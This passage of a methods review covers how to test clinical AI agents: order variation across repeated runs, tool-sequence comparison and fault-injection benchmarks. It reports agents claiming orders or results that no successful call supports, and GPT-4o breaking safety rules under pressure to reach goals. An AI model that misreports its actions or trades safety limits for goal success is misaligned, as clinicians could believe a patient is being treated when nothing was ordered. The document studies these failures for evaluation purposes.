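Pass^k counts successes, so it gives the same score to an agent that makes the same mistake five times and one that makes five different mistakes. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the orders themselves. They used the first ten tasks from each of the five MedAgentBench categories that can involve a write. In these tasks, the agent records a blood pressure, makes a referral, or orders magnesium, potassium or a repeat HbA1C test if the patient's results call for it.

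They tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per parameter so they could run on a single consumer graphics card. The team wanted models that a hospital could run itself if it could not send records to an outside company. Each model ran every task five times at a temperature of 0.05 and five times at 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. They avoided a temperature of zero because they had found that repeated requests on that computer would then give identical answers.

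The five runs of one task, with the same model and temperature, form a group. An ordering group is one in which at least one run placed an order. Bellibatlu and colleagues then used six measures:

| Measure | What it detects within a group |
| --- | --- |
| Order-set divergence | Any difference in the orders, including their address, their content or a missing order |
| Omission split | Some runs place an order and others place none |
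| Endpoint divergence | Runs that place orders send them to different addresses |
| Clinical-content divergence | Runs that place orders differ in a code, recorded value, drug, dose, unit, rate or route |
| Trajectory first-divergence | The turn at which the runs first differ, if they do |
| Verdict instability | The benchmark passes some runs and fails others |

The order-set, omission, endpoint and content measures use only ordering groups, since an agent that never orders anything cannot vary its orders. Two runs may give the same referral different labels, such as "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral", but the same procedure code. Order-set divergence counts this as a difference, but clinical-content divergence does not.

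| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average pass rate | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |
| Ordering groups, out of 50 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Order-set divergence | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Omission split | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Endpoint divergence | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical-content divergence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Groups whose trajectories differ, out of 50 | 28 | 49 | 35 | 50 |
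| Verdict instability, out of 50 | 5 | 12 | 11 | 21 |

With Llama at 0.7, the orders varied in all 43 ordering groups. In 26 of them, the agent placed an order in some runs and not in others. Of the 72 runs without an order, 61 ended with the agent declaring that it had finished. Some tasks require an order only if a result is low or old, so a difference between runs can mean either that the agent missed a necessary order or that it placed an unnecessary one. The study doesn't separate these cases.

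In 28 of the 43 groups, the runs that did place an order differed in the code, dose or measured substance they recorded. One task gave a blood pressure of 118/77. The agent filed "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure in one run, 118 under the code for diastolic pressure in another, and 77 under the diastolic code in a third. In a magnesium task, one run ordered a gram of the drug, while another filed a measurement instead.

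Much of this variation did not show in the benchmark's scores. In the 22 groups mentioned earlier, all five runs failed, but with different orders. All ten groups in which Qwen's orders varied at 0.7 also failed every run. A developer who looked only at the scores would see a stable failure and might search for a single cause.

Both models' orders varied more at the higher temperature. Part of Llama's increase came from tasks in which it had placed no order at 0.05, but the effect remained among the 20 tasks with orders at both temperatures. The size of the effect is less certain, because the ten tasks in a category are much alike. All of Qwen's increase, for example, came from referrals.

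### Orders that a real server would reject

In some runs, Llama and Qwen sent orders to the wrong address. A program creates a referral on a FHIR server by posting it to the address for service requests, but these models sometimes posted it to the server's general address. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the effect by sending an identical service request to both addresses on the server software that MedAgentBench uses. The server created the order at the service request address and returned an error at the general one.

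The agents never saw that error because MedAgentBench's harness had reported success, so the test gives no evidence about whether they would have corrected the address.

The false success messages did not inflate the scores in this study, since none of the 251 passing runs had used an address that the server would refuse. They may have lowered the scores, because agents that saw no error had no chance to correct their mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that test environments return the same errors as a real server, and point out that a refused order leaves nothing in the record, so it doesn't require a reset. The harness would still need a way to recognise a bad order without storing the good ones, but a simple rule about addresses would have been enough here.

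### Why the number of runs matters

Most of the counts above are of groups that varied at all across five runs. With ten runs, more groups would have varied, even if the agent had behaved the same way. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of runs whose orders differ.

Suppose five runs produce order A three times, order B once and no order once. Of the ten pairs of runs, the three pairs with order A in both runs match and the other seven differ, so the pairwise disagreement is 0.7. "Ever diverged" would be yes.

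Let *p*_i be the chance that a run produces a particular result *i*, where placing no order is also a result. For any pair of independent runs, the chance that they differ is 1 − Σ*p*_i². More runs provide more pairs, but each pair has the same chance of differing, so the expected average stays the same and only its precision improves. The chance that a group of *n* runs contains at least one difference is 1 − Σ*p*_i^*n*, which rises with *n*. Take an agent that places the correct order 90% of the time and no order 10% of the time:

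| Runs | Expected pairwise disagreement | Chance of at least one difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

In the study, average pairwise disagreement rose from 0.08 to 0.29 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.78 for Llama as the temperature increased. These averages depend slightly on the number of runs, because a task on which the agent rarely orders anything may become an ordering group only after many runs. Agreement also doesn't imply correctness, since an agent that orders 20 mEq instead of the correct 30 in every run has a pairwise disagreement of zero.

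### Do stronger models vary as much?

Bellibatlu and colleagues say their study shows that orders can vary between runs without the score reflecting it, but not how often this happens elsewhere. They tested two small, compressed models on one benchmark, using the original MedAgentBench program, which requires agents to write web requests by hand. That step caused many of the failures, and the revised version by Chen and colleagues removes it. On the ten tasks where Qwen's orders had varied, a less compressed version of the model no longer sent orders to different addresses in different runs, but on every task it left out the order in some runs, so the variation remained.

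The most important limit is that no agent passed a task in all five runs while changing the clinical content of its orders. The study shows that agents fail inconsistently, but not that an agent which reliably passes a task might order different things for the same patient.

Data on stronger models mostly concern success, not the orders themselves. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on clinical questions with the same setup. When the agent searched for evidence in text records, its overall score stayed between 59.3 and 59.6. Scores on individual questions were less stable, and any two runs gave the same score on roughly 80% to 92% of questions, depending on the benchmark and on whether the model searched the record or received it directly.

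Outside medicine, *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks in desktop software, and *AgentLens* (2026) ran the mid-range model GLM-5.1 five times on coding tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. The table also includes GPT-5.5's results on PhysicianBench.

| Model and test | Runs per task | Passed every run | Passed some runs | Passed none |
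| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, desktop tasks | 5 | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| GLM-5.1, coding tasks | 5 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5, business tasks | 20 | 48% | 32% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, business tasks | 20 | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4, business tasks | 20 | 25% | 66% | 9% |
| Kimi-K3, business tasks | 20 | 13% | 80% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5, PhysicianBench | 3 | 28% | 28–55% | 17–44% |

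The ranges for GPT-5.5 are calculated from its average score and the share of tasks it passed in every run. The published pass@3 of 57.4% can't narrow them, because three runs on each of 100 tasks should give a whole percentage. For the business tasks, the table uses the number of tasks passed in all 20 runs. The paper's pass^20 figures are mostly higher because they use the (*c*/*n*)^*k* formula, which gives partial credit to a task with 19 successes.

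The average success rate is not enough to choose an agent. On the business tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 65% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra passed 58%, but Astra passed 231 tasks on every run, while GPT-5.4 did so for 128. A company that needs the same request to succeed every day might reasonably prefer Astra if its requests resemble the tasks Astra handles reliably.

For the reason given above, we can't compare the share of tasks with mixed results between tests that used different numbers of runs. It is fairer to compare how often two runs of the same agent on the same task would get different verdicts. This would happen about 2% of the time for Astra on the desktop tasks, and between 19% and 37% of the time for GPT-5.5 on PhysicianBench. Some of this gap probably comes from the tasks, since PhysicianBench requires long clinical plans and uses a language model to grade parts of them. In the business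 tests, a language model also played the customer, so the agents did not receive the same messages in every run.

Strong models therefore vary too, sometimes a great deal, but none of these results measure how often a model would change a dose or leave out an order from one run to the next. PhysicianBench would be a good benchmark for measuring this, because its server stores each order and its logs keep every tool call. Researchers could apply the measures of Bellibatlu and colleagues to those records.

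Until then, testers have to measure how often their own agent's results differ when nothing has changed, with the model, temperature and server they plan to use. With Llama at temperature 0.7, two unchanged runs of an ordering task produced different orders 78% of the time, so a different order after a change to a tool's description would be almost no evidence that the change had an effect. With Qwen at 0.05, the figure was 8%, so a different order would be worth following up.

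## How does a small set of tools make changes in behaviour readable?

Once a tester knows how much unchanged runs differ, they can change one thing and see what the agent does differently. A pass rate can show that more runs fail after the change, but not at which step they go wrong. If the agent has only a few tools, the tester can write each run as a short sequence of named steps and compare the sequences. The correct potassium run described earlier becomes *search, calculate, order, finish*.

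### How many runs are possible?

If an agent makes *k* calls and can choose any of *n* tools each time, there are *n*^*k* possible sequences of tool names. Five calls can form 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences with four tools, and 24⁵ = 7,962,624 with the 24 tools in HealthCraft.

Including the arguments increases both counts. With ten possible sets of arguments for each tool, five calls allow about 102 million sequences with four tools and 796 billion with 24. Most of these never occur, because no sensible agent calls a calculator five times in a row, and a call to `finish` ends the run. The number of acceptable sequences matters more to a tester than the number of possible ones.

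Suppose a run of the potassium task is acceptable if the agent places exactly one order, looks up the potassium level before placing it, and ends with `finish`. All other calls must be lookups or calculations, since neither changes the record. Only 17 of the 1,024 five-call sequences satisfy this rule, and a clinician could read all of them. With 24 tools, 16 of which only read or calculate, the same rule would allow 1,473 sequences. A program could check the rule just as easily, but nobody is likely to read every sequence it allows, so a bad one could go unnoticed.

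A small set of tools makes runs easy to compare only if the tools also take narrow arguments. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent only two tools and a finishing action, with a limit of six turns, so at most 63 sequences of names can end in an answer. But one of the tools runs any Python code the agent writes. Two runs can both have the sequence *retrieve, run code, finish* although one program picks the latest blood test and the other picks the first. To find the difference, the tester has to compare the programs, which is much harder than comparing narrow arguments such as a drug and a dose.

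### From raw runs to a comparison

The comparison has five steps:

1. Put equivalent calls into one form.
2. List the acceptable routes, including those whose steps can come in a different order.
3. Find the first call in each run that no acceptable route allows.
4. Count how often each step occurs with and without the change.
5. Check whether the difference is larger than the noise floor.

The first step prevents differences in wording from looking like differences in behaviour. Gurram's checking program ignores capitalisation and the order of the drugs in a pair, and it converts dates and times to one format. Switching off only the time conversion lowered the models' measured accuracy from 46.8% to 44.1% on exactly the same runs.

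For the second and third steps, *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) describes a method that also works when several routes are correct. Sigdel and Baral write a set of acceptable sequences for each task, with branches and some steps in no fixed order. A program then checks whether each valid call fits at least one of these sequences, given what the agent has learned so far. In the full potassium task, for example, an agent has to look up the level before ordering anything, but it may order either the drug or the follow-up test first.

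This measure differs from the first-divergence measure described earlier, which compares runs with each other. Two runs can diverge at their second call and both be correct.

The list of routes can be wrong. In the 360 of 945 tasks whose stored answer sequence contradicted the request, Gurram most often found the wrong product (96 tasks) or the wrong number of forecast days (91). In 58 tasks, the stored set of tools was wrong. A correct run would appear to go wrong at the step where the list contains the error. If many runs depart from the list at the same step, the tester should check the list before blaming the agent.

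### A potassium result marked "preliminary"

Laboratories sometimes release a result before they have fully checked it, and a FHIR record can then give the result's status as "preliminary" instead of "final". Suppose a tester changes only this field in the record of the invented patient whose potassium level is 3.2, and runs the agent ten times with each version. The agent places the order in nine runs with the unchanged record and in four with the preliminary result.

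Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so uneven a split if the label has no effect. In that case, the 13 orders are equally likely to fall in any 13 of the 20 runs. The chance that exactly nine of them fall in the unchanged group is

C(10, 9) × C(10, 4) / C(20, 13) = 2,100 / 77,520 ≈ 0.027.

The only more extreme split in the same direction, ten orders to three, adds 0.0015 to the probability. Counting the equally extreme splits in the other direction doubles the total, giving a two-sided *p* of about 0.057.

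This is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so ten runs each are too few to establish or rule out that the label matters. If the true rates were 90% and 40%, an experiment of this size would produce a *p* below 0.05 only about 47% of the time. With 20 runs each and the same rates (18 orders and eight), *p* would be about 0.002.

Suppose the logs of the original 20 runs contain the following steps:

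| Step | Result final, 10 runs | Result preliminary, 10 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks up the potassium level | 10 | 10 |
| Looks it up again | 0 | 6 |
| Calculates a dose | 10 | 4 |
| Orders 30 mEq | 9 | 4 |
| Claims in the final message to have placed an order | 10 | 4 |

When the lookup returns a preliminary result, the agent places an order in every run where it calculates a dose. The change in behaviour comes earlier, between the lookup and the calculation. In six runs, the agent looks up the level again instead of calculating a dose, gets the same preliminary result, and finishes with a message that it has not placed an order. A developer who knew only that the pass rate had fallen to 40% might rewrite the order tool's description, which would probably not help.

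In the one failure with a final result, however, the agent claims an order that it never placed, as in the earlier example. All seven failed runs leave the acceptable routes at the same point, by reaching `finish` without an order, and the pass rate counts them equally. But the false claim is more dangerous, because staff might believe that the patient is about to receive potassium.

The second lookup occurs in none of the ten runs with a final result and six of the ten with a preliminary one, which gives a *p* of about 0.011. This is lower than the 0.057 for the orders, but a tester who reports the most striking of five rows has had five chances to find a low *p*. Multiplying by five, a simple and cautious correction, gives 0.054. It would be better to choose the step before the experiment or confirm the result with new runs.

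The tester also has to decide whether waiting for a final result is a mistake, because the task's dosing rule does not cover preliminary results. If a clinician accepts both waiting and ordering, all ten runs with the preliminary result pass. The pass rate rises from 90% to 100%, although the agent has stopped ordering the drug in most runs.

### When a model seems robust because it does nothing

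Gurram's paired experiment contains an example of a misleading score. The agent had three tools for each type of task, and the experiment replaced one argument in its first call. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it.

Error rates hardly changed for two of the seven models, rising from 94.9% to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 66.9% to 69.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was rarely an argument to replace. It often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. GPT-4o-mini executed no call in 95 of its 175 runs, often because its calls were invalid. The small changes in error rate are therefore not good evidence that these models dealt well with wrong data.

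In an earlier version of the analysis, Gurram reported that Gemini rejected 95% of the wrong arguments. Gurram withdrew that analysis after finding that the "rejection" rate mostly measured whether a model had called a tool at all. A tester therefore has to define each step, not just name it, so that an agent gets credit for resisting a fault only if it encountered that fault.

The steps also separate the 286 runs that were correct without the replacement and wrong with it:

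| What happened after the replacement | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| The agent never repeated the call with the correct argument | 157 |
| It left out a required call | 48 |
| It declined to complete the task | 39 |
| It claimed a result or action that no successful call supported | 27 |
| Its answer contained wrong values | 9 |
| All its calls were invalid | 6 |

A program that compares the patient in each executed call with the patient in the request might catch many of the 157 failures, but it couldn't supply the missing calls in the next group, so a developer would deal with the two groups differently.

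Grading methods that ignored the agent's steps missed most of the increase in errors. Three language models compared each final answer with a description of the task, and their majority verdicts showed an increase of 2.5 percentage points instead of 22. Text matching showed a decrease of 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city still contains many of the expected words.

Each model ran a task only once in each condition, and two identical sets of GPT-4o-mini runs at a temperature of zero gave different verdicts about 15% of the time. Averaged over all 1,085 pairs, this variation is much too small to explain the 22-point increase (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5). It could easily explain GPT-4o-mini's increase of 2.9 points.

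### Errors that move from one step to another

A change can alter many steps without altering the pass rate. Sigdel and Baral tested whether the form of a tool's description affects how well an agent uses it. In one condition, they described the tools in ordinary prose. In another, they gave the agent a schema, a formal list of each tool's fields, data types and allowed values. A third condition added detailed messages about invalid calls. The prose and the schemas contained the same information, and the tools never changed.

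The paper sets out a larger study but reports only a pilot, in which one very small model with half a billion parameters attempted eight software-repair and diagnosis tasks. It solved none of them in any condition, so the pass rate gives no information about the descriptions. The average numbers of faulty calls per run do differ:

| Type of call | Prose | Schema |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broke the tool's format | 5.39 | 3.72 |
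| Had a valid format but failed when it ran | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Had a valid format but did not help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 |

The schemas reduced formatting mistakes, but mainly by replacing malformed calls with well-formed, useless ones. The three rows add up to about 6.9 faulty calls with prose and 6.8 with schemas. The step limits averaged seven, so nearly every step was faulty either way.

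A call could count as unhelpful only if it passed the format check, and more calls passed with the schemas. The increase in unhelpful calls from 0.93 to 3.03 therefore doesn't mean that the schemas made the model choose worse actions. A tester who reports the number of unhelpful calls should also report the number of valid calls.

The detailed error messages had no visible benefit. The published averages with and without them are identical to two decimal places, which is odd because the model received different text after an invalid call. Before concluding that such messages are useless, a tester should check that they reached the model, and then test them with a model that can solve at least some of the tasks.

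Gurram provides better evidence that descriptions can affect results. When a rerun listed each tool's arguments, which the original instructions had left out, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on unaltered tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. This shows that a model can lose a large part of its score because it has to guess the name of a field. It doesn't show that schemas are better than prose, because the new descriptions also contained more information.

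### Which steps affect the result?

A step that becomes more common in failed runs may not be causing the failures. An agent might look up a result twice because it is already confused, and then fail for another reason. To establish a cause, a tester has to change individual steps at random.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, did this in ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with contacts, messages and reminders. Each time the agent, GPT-5 nano, proposed a tool call, the harness randomly, with equal odds, either executed the call directly or first sent it to a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, which could approve or replace it.

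Because chance alone decided which calls the stronger model reviewed, reviewed and unreviewed calls should be alike on average. The effect of a review at one step is the expected value of

*Y*(1) − *Y*(0),

where *Y*(1) is the final score of the run with a review at that step and *Y*(0) is the score without one. Nobody can observe both for the same run, but randomisation makes it possible to estimate their average difference for each tool. This includes effects on everything the agent does afterwards.

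The experiment covered 33 tools and 3,096 runs. Across all calls involving time and calculations, review raised the final score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one tool in that group, which turns a date and time into a timestamp, the estimate was 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). The group average could therefore hide a step where review is especially useful.

However, these intervals do not correct for the number of tools. Even if review had no effect on any of the 33, we would still expect one or two intervals to exclude zero. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming such results in a separate experiment, with the comparison chosen in advance.

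A smaller set of tools would make this kind of experiment more precise, because the agent would use each tool more often. If the total number of calls stayed the same and was spread evenly, an agent with four tools would call each one about eight times as often as an agent with 33, and the intervals would be roughly a third as wide.

The same runs can also help predict the effect of a rule such as "review every cancellation". In the shop tasks of τ-bench, Sawarni and colleagues used 2,280 randomised runs to predict the benefit of nine such rules, then tested each rule in 456 new runs. Eight of the nine measured benefits fell within the predicted intervals. A clinical tester could similarly randomise whether each lookup returns a preliminary or final result, so that each run provides several comparisons instead of one.

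### What a small tool surface removes

Giving the agent fewer tools makes its behaviour easier to follow, but it also changes the task, most obviously because the agent no longer has to choose among many tools. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that even choosing among five tools can be hard. Its benchmark has 107 tasks based on medical images and reports, each with a clinician-verified route of about three tool calls. The first problem was the format or handling of a call in 58.3% of failures and the choice of tool in 41.6%.

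They then told three models which tool to use at each step but left the arguments and the final answer to the models. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 31.3 to 66.4, and GPT-5.4's rose from 31.5 to 49.5. This help also prevented the models from stopping too early, so the gain doesn't come from tool choice alone. A test that offers only the tools on the correct route gives part of the same help, so its scores will probably overstate how well an agent would do if it had to find the route itself.

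The benchmark also shows the risk of listing only one route. In 99.2% of runs, the agent made fewer tool calls than the clinicians' route included, which Ashraf and colleagues interpret as stopping too soon. Yet GPT-5.4 scored 60.7 without tools, almost twice its score with them. The comparison is imperfect because the model may not have received the image in the same form in both tests. Still, a model that can interpret a scan directly may not need a tool to describe it, so skipping that call could be sensible.

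Results from much larger tool sets suggest that the number of tools is only part of the problem. ComplexMCP gives agents more than 300 tools in simulated software. When Li and colleagues added more irrelevant tools, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded less often, but there was little effect on the newer Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4. A test with few tools may therefore overstate the ability of recent models less than it did for older ones.

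Even so, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed only 55.3% of the 47 tasks, compared with 93.6% for three human volunteers using the same tools. The tasks are hard partly because the tools depend on each other. For example, an agent may have to find the recipient's identifier and unblock the contact before it can send a message.

Li and colleagues also tried giving the models a shorter list. A program selected the tools whose descriptions most resembled the request:

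| Tools available to the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, more than 300 | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| 60 selected tools | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| 30 selected tools | 13.5% | 11.3% |

The fall probably happened because the program left out necessary tools that the request didn't mention. For example, a request to send a message contains nothing about unblocking a contact. Some tasks also need more than 30 different tools, so no list of 30 could be enough for them.

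Despite these results, a small set of tools can still work if the tester works backwards from the acceptable routes and includes every tool they require. But the tester may not think of every sensible route, and an agent that lacks a necessary tool can look just like an agent that doesn't know what to do. An increase in failed calls is a useful warning of missing tools. With 30 tools, Gemini 3 Flash made about 6.5 well-formed but unsuccessful calls per run, compared with 0.7 when it had the full set.

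The four-tool potassium test has a gap of this kind. It includes no search for existing drug orders, so it can't distinguish an agent that would check whether another doctor has already ordered potassium from one that wouldn't. Agents may well skip this check, since Li and colleagues often saw them assume that nothing had been done before they started. For example, agents added an item to a shopping cart and paid without looking at what was already in it.

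Adding an order search would raise the number of five-call sequences from 1,024 to 3,125. Under the same rule, the number of acceptable sequences would rise from 17 to 43. A clinician could still read all 43, so leaving the tool out saves the tester very little work.

The available tools also affect what a departure means. In the preliminary-result example, the agent cannot phone the laboratory or ask a doctor, so its only check is to look up the level again. With a messaging tool, it might have asked a doctor whether to wait.

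The sequence of steps shows where behaviour changed, but not why. The six runs with a second lookup could come from an agent that treats preliminary results with caution, or from one that repeats a search whenever a reply contains an unusual word. To separate these explanations, the tester could try leaving the status as "final" and changing something clinically unimportant, such as the laboratory's name. If second lookups become just as common, caution about preliminary results is a poor explanation. If they don't, caution becomes more plausible, though the model might still be reacting to the word "preliminary" without considering how reliable the result is. The agent's own written explanation can suggest what to test next, but it doesn't prove what led to the call.

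## What happens when a tool fails or returns wrong information?

Hospital software sometimes times out, returns an old result or rejects a request it accepted last week. Engineers call causing such faults on purpose in a test fault injection. Ghafouri planted errors in runs that had already finished, which shows whether a judge notices them. If the tester plants the error in a tool's reply during the run, the agent can still notice it, work around it or make it worse.

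### Where stress can enter

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) sorts sources of stress by the stage of a tool call they affect. It tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, on short tasks that each need one call to a deterministic tool. It then disturbed the tasks in 14 ways, each in light, medium and heavy versions. The models succeeded on 97.9% of undisturbed tasks. The table gives their average success rates under stress, with invented examples from the potassium task.

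| Where the stress enters | Example | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool description | The search tool has an obscure name such as `svc_17` | 91.8% |
| Request | The doctor asks about potassium but also mentions yesterday's magnesium | 77.3% |
| Returned evidence | The reply lacks the potassium value or contains two conflicting ones | 45.5% |
| Running conditions | The search times out or returns part of the result | 68.8% |

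The last two rows are not quite comparable. For faults in the running conditions, a model had to report the call's status, the type of failure, whether to retry and the final result, and it failed the test if it got any of these wrong. Models judged correctly whether to retry 94.9% of the time but gave the right final result only 73.8% of the time.

The hardest of the 14 disturbances removed part of the returned evidence, and models succeeded in only 14.2% of these cases. A human annotator checked 60 of them and found at least part of the answer still present in 41 of the altered replies. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the tasks are not systematically unsolvable. This is true of the light versions, where the annotator could recover something in all 20 cases, but in the heavy versions the annotator could do so in only 7 of 20. When a value really is missing, an agent that reports the gap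 has behaved well, yet the benchmark counts the run as a failure because it accepts only the original answer. A clinical test should have a different answer key for such cases. For example, if the reply contains no potassium level, the agent should look again or tell the doctor.

Zheng and colleagues also combined stresses in pairs and found that success was lower than under the more harmful stress alone. That would happen even if the stresses acted independently, in which case success under both should be roughly the product of the two separate rates. For the medium versions, the average rates of 62% and 89% give about 55%, and the measured rate was 45%. For the heavy versions, 29% and 72% give about 21%, and the measured rate was 20%. So there is some sign that medium stresses make each other worse, but none that heavy ones do.

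The ranking in the table depends on which disturbances the testers chose. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used 22 disturbances based on faults that developers had reported or researchers had documented. Across 21 mostly small models, misleading information about the tools reduced accuracy by roughly 40%, more than any other group of disturbances. In *ToolRobustBench*, changes to tool descriptions did the least harm. But *ToolRobustBench* mainly made names and descriptions less clear, while *AgentRobustBench* added a similar tool with a tempting label such as "Fast" and made the right tool's description misleading. An agent can often work out what an obscure name means but is much less likely to detect a plausible false claim.

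Knowing where a failure begins can help a developer choose a fix. When Zheng and colleagues put plain names next to the obscure ones, GPT-5.4 mini went from completing 21 of 30 tasks to completing all 30. On 30 tasks with difficult requests, they told the same model to reason step by step about the arguments, but its score stayed at 21. Many of its wrong arguments came from picking the wrong tool first.

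### Longer runs and noisier tools

ToolRobustBench tests a single call, so it can't show what happens when small problems accumulate. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) examines this in TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips while following common-sense rules, such as not booking two journeys at the same time, and hard limits from the user, such as a budget. Benchmark runs usually last 10 to 20 steps. In one variant, Jiang and Tang extended them to more than 50 steps, with no feedback or human help. In another, the tools sometimes returned temporary errors, partial output or slightly wrong formatting.

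Agents followed fewer rules in both variants, and they broke the user's hard limits more often than the common-sense rules. An itinerary could look reasonable and still exceed the budget. A clinical agent might write an otherwise sensible treatment plan that includes a drug the doctor had ruled out. A grader should therefore check explicit limits separately from the plan's overall quality.

The result for long runs has a simpler explanation than pressure, which is that more steps give an agent more chances to break a rule. An agent with a constant 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step would break one in 14% of 15-step runs and about 40% of 50-step runs. To show that agents become less careful over time, a tester would have to compare violations per step early and late in the run.

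Jiang and Tang's main experiment covered 1,000 cases, 50 of them medical, using urgent requests and goals that agents could often reach only by breaking a rule. Under high pressure, the share of safety rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71% to 55%, while its success in reaching the goal rose from 61% to 69%. Jiang and Tang interpret this as agents giving up safety to protect the goal, which fits GPT-4o and, more weakly, Llama 3 70B. The other three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Qwen3, did worse on both measures, which looks more like ordinary failure under difficult conditions. The experiment relied on wording and impossible goals rather than tool faults, so the only evidence on noisy tools comes from the smaller TravelPlanner study.

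### Making faults repeatable

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes one way to make random faults repeatable. A program uses a fixed random seed to decide whether each step gets a fault, much as HealthCraft generates its patient records. The seed depends on the task, the step and several other settings, so a rerun with the same settings produces the same faults. One of those settings is the recovery method under test, so two methods can face different faults on the same task, and the comparison is fair on average but not fault by fault. Leaving the method out of the seed would let testers compare methods on the same faults.

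In that design, every eligible step has the same chance of a fault, so the risk of at least one fault grows with the number of calls. If that chance is 10%, a potassium run with four calls has a 34% chance of at least one fault, and a run with 27 calls, the average in PhysicianBench, has a 94% chance. A benchmark that applies the same fault rate to all tasks therefore tests long tasks much more severely than short ones.

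A tester also needs to know what the agent should do after each fault. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) controls this with three kinds of run. In the first, retrying can work. In the second, one tool stays blocked, so the agent has to switch to another. In the third, every route is blocked, so the agent should stop and ask for help. Without this control, an agent that always retries may look robust only because the faults happened to clear.

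Seven models attempted ten sets of mostly customer-service tasks, with a 40% chance of a fault on most tool calls. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. The scores leave out the third kind of run because the original benchmarks give no credit for stopping. In a hospital, stopping would be one of the most important behaviours to test.

A more serious gap for clinical use is that, in both this benchmark and AgentRobustBench, the harness never carries out a call that times out, so retrying is always safe. AgentRobustBench even gives full credit to a model that repeats the correct call. An agent trained or selected on such tests could learn to repeat any order that times out, including one the record system has already stored.

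### Six faults in a patient's record

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, built a clinical fault test that does check what the record system stored. They started from MedAgentBench's patients and tasks, but their server carries out the agent's orders. After setting aside some tasks for development, they had 255 test tasks, of which 60 require a change to the record. They assigned 806 faults to these tasks in six classes:

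| Fault class | What happens | Faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface drift | The search rejects the argument `patient`, while its public documentation lists `subject` | 152 |
| Temporary error | A call returns a "service unavailable" error | 255 |
| Stale or incomplete evidence | The search returns an old result | 71 |
| Patient mismatch | The reply contains another patient's results | 104 |
| Conflicting sources | A stored preliminary result contradicts the official record | 104 |
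| Ambiguous write | An order times out, and the agent can't tell from the reply whether the server stored it | 120 |

The agent can always get the correct information through the public tools. For example, when the search returns an old potassium level, the agent can find the current one by another documented route.

A run counts as a safe success only if three things are true: the answer is right (*A*), the record contains the required change (*S*), and it contains no forbidden change (*U*). In symbols,

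*Y* = 1 if *A* and *S* and not *U*, and *Y* = 0 otherwise.

Forbidden changes include duplicate orders, orders for the wrong patient and orders with the wrong content. Suppose the agent finds the potassium level of 3.2 and orders 30 mEq twice. The record then contains the required order and a duplicate, so *Y* = 0. If the agent orders nothing, *Y* is also 0, but Zhan and colleagues don't call the record unsafe because it contains no forbidden change. An omission can still harm the patient, so a low number of unsafe records does not mean that patients were safe.

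Zhan and colleagues tested eight open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. One model ran both with and without extended reasoning, which made nine configurations. Some models did poorly even without faults. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, solved only 13% of the tasks, so its failures under faults mostly reflect its general ability. They therefore looked at the tasks each configuration had solved without faults. On those tasks, agents with no extra protection failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with an assigned fault.

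This range could overstate or understate the effect of the faults. The tasks were ones that an agent had solved once, and it might have failed some of them on a second attempt even without a fault. The models used greedy decoding, which should keep this effect small. However, the count also includes runs in which the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, which understates how harmful faults are when they occur. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a frontier model would fail.

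### When a timeout hides a stored order

The ambiguous writes come in two versions. In a committed timeout, the server stores the order and then returns a message that the outcome is unknown. In an uncommitted timeout, it returns the same message without storing anything. Each version occurs once in each of the 60 tasks that need a write.

Suppose the agent orders 30 mEq of potassium for the invented patient P1 and receives this message. Three simple responses lead to different records:

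| What the agent does next | If the server stored the order | If it did not |
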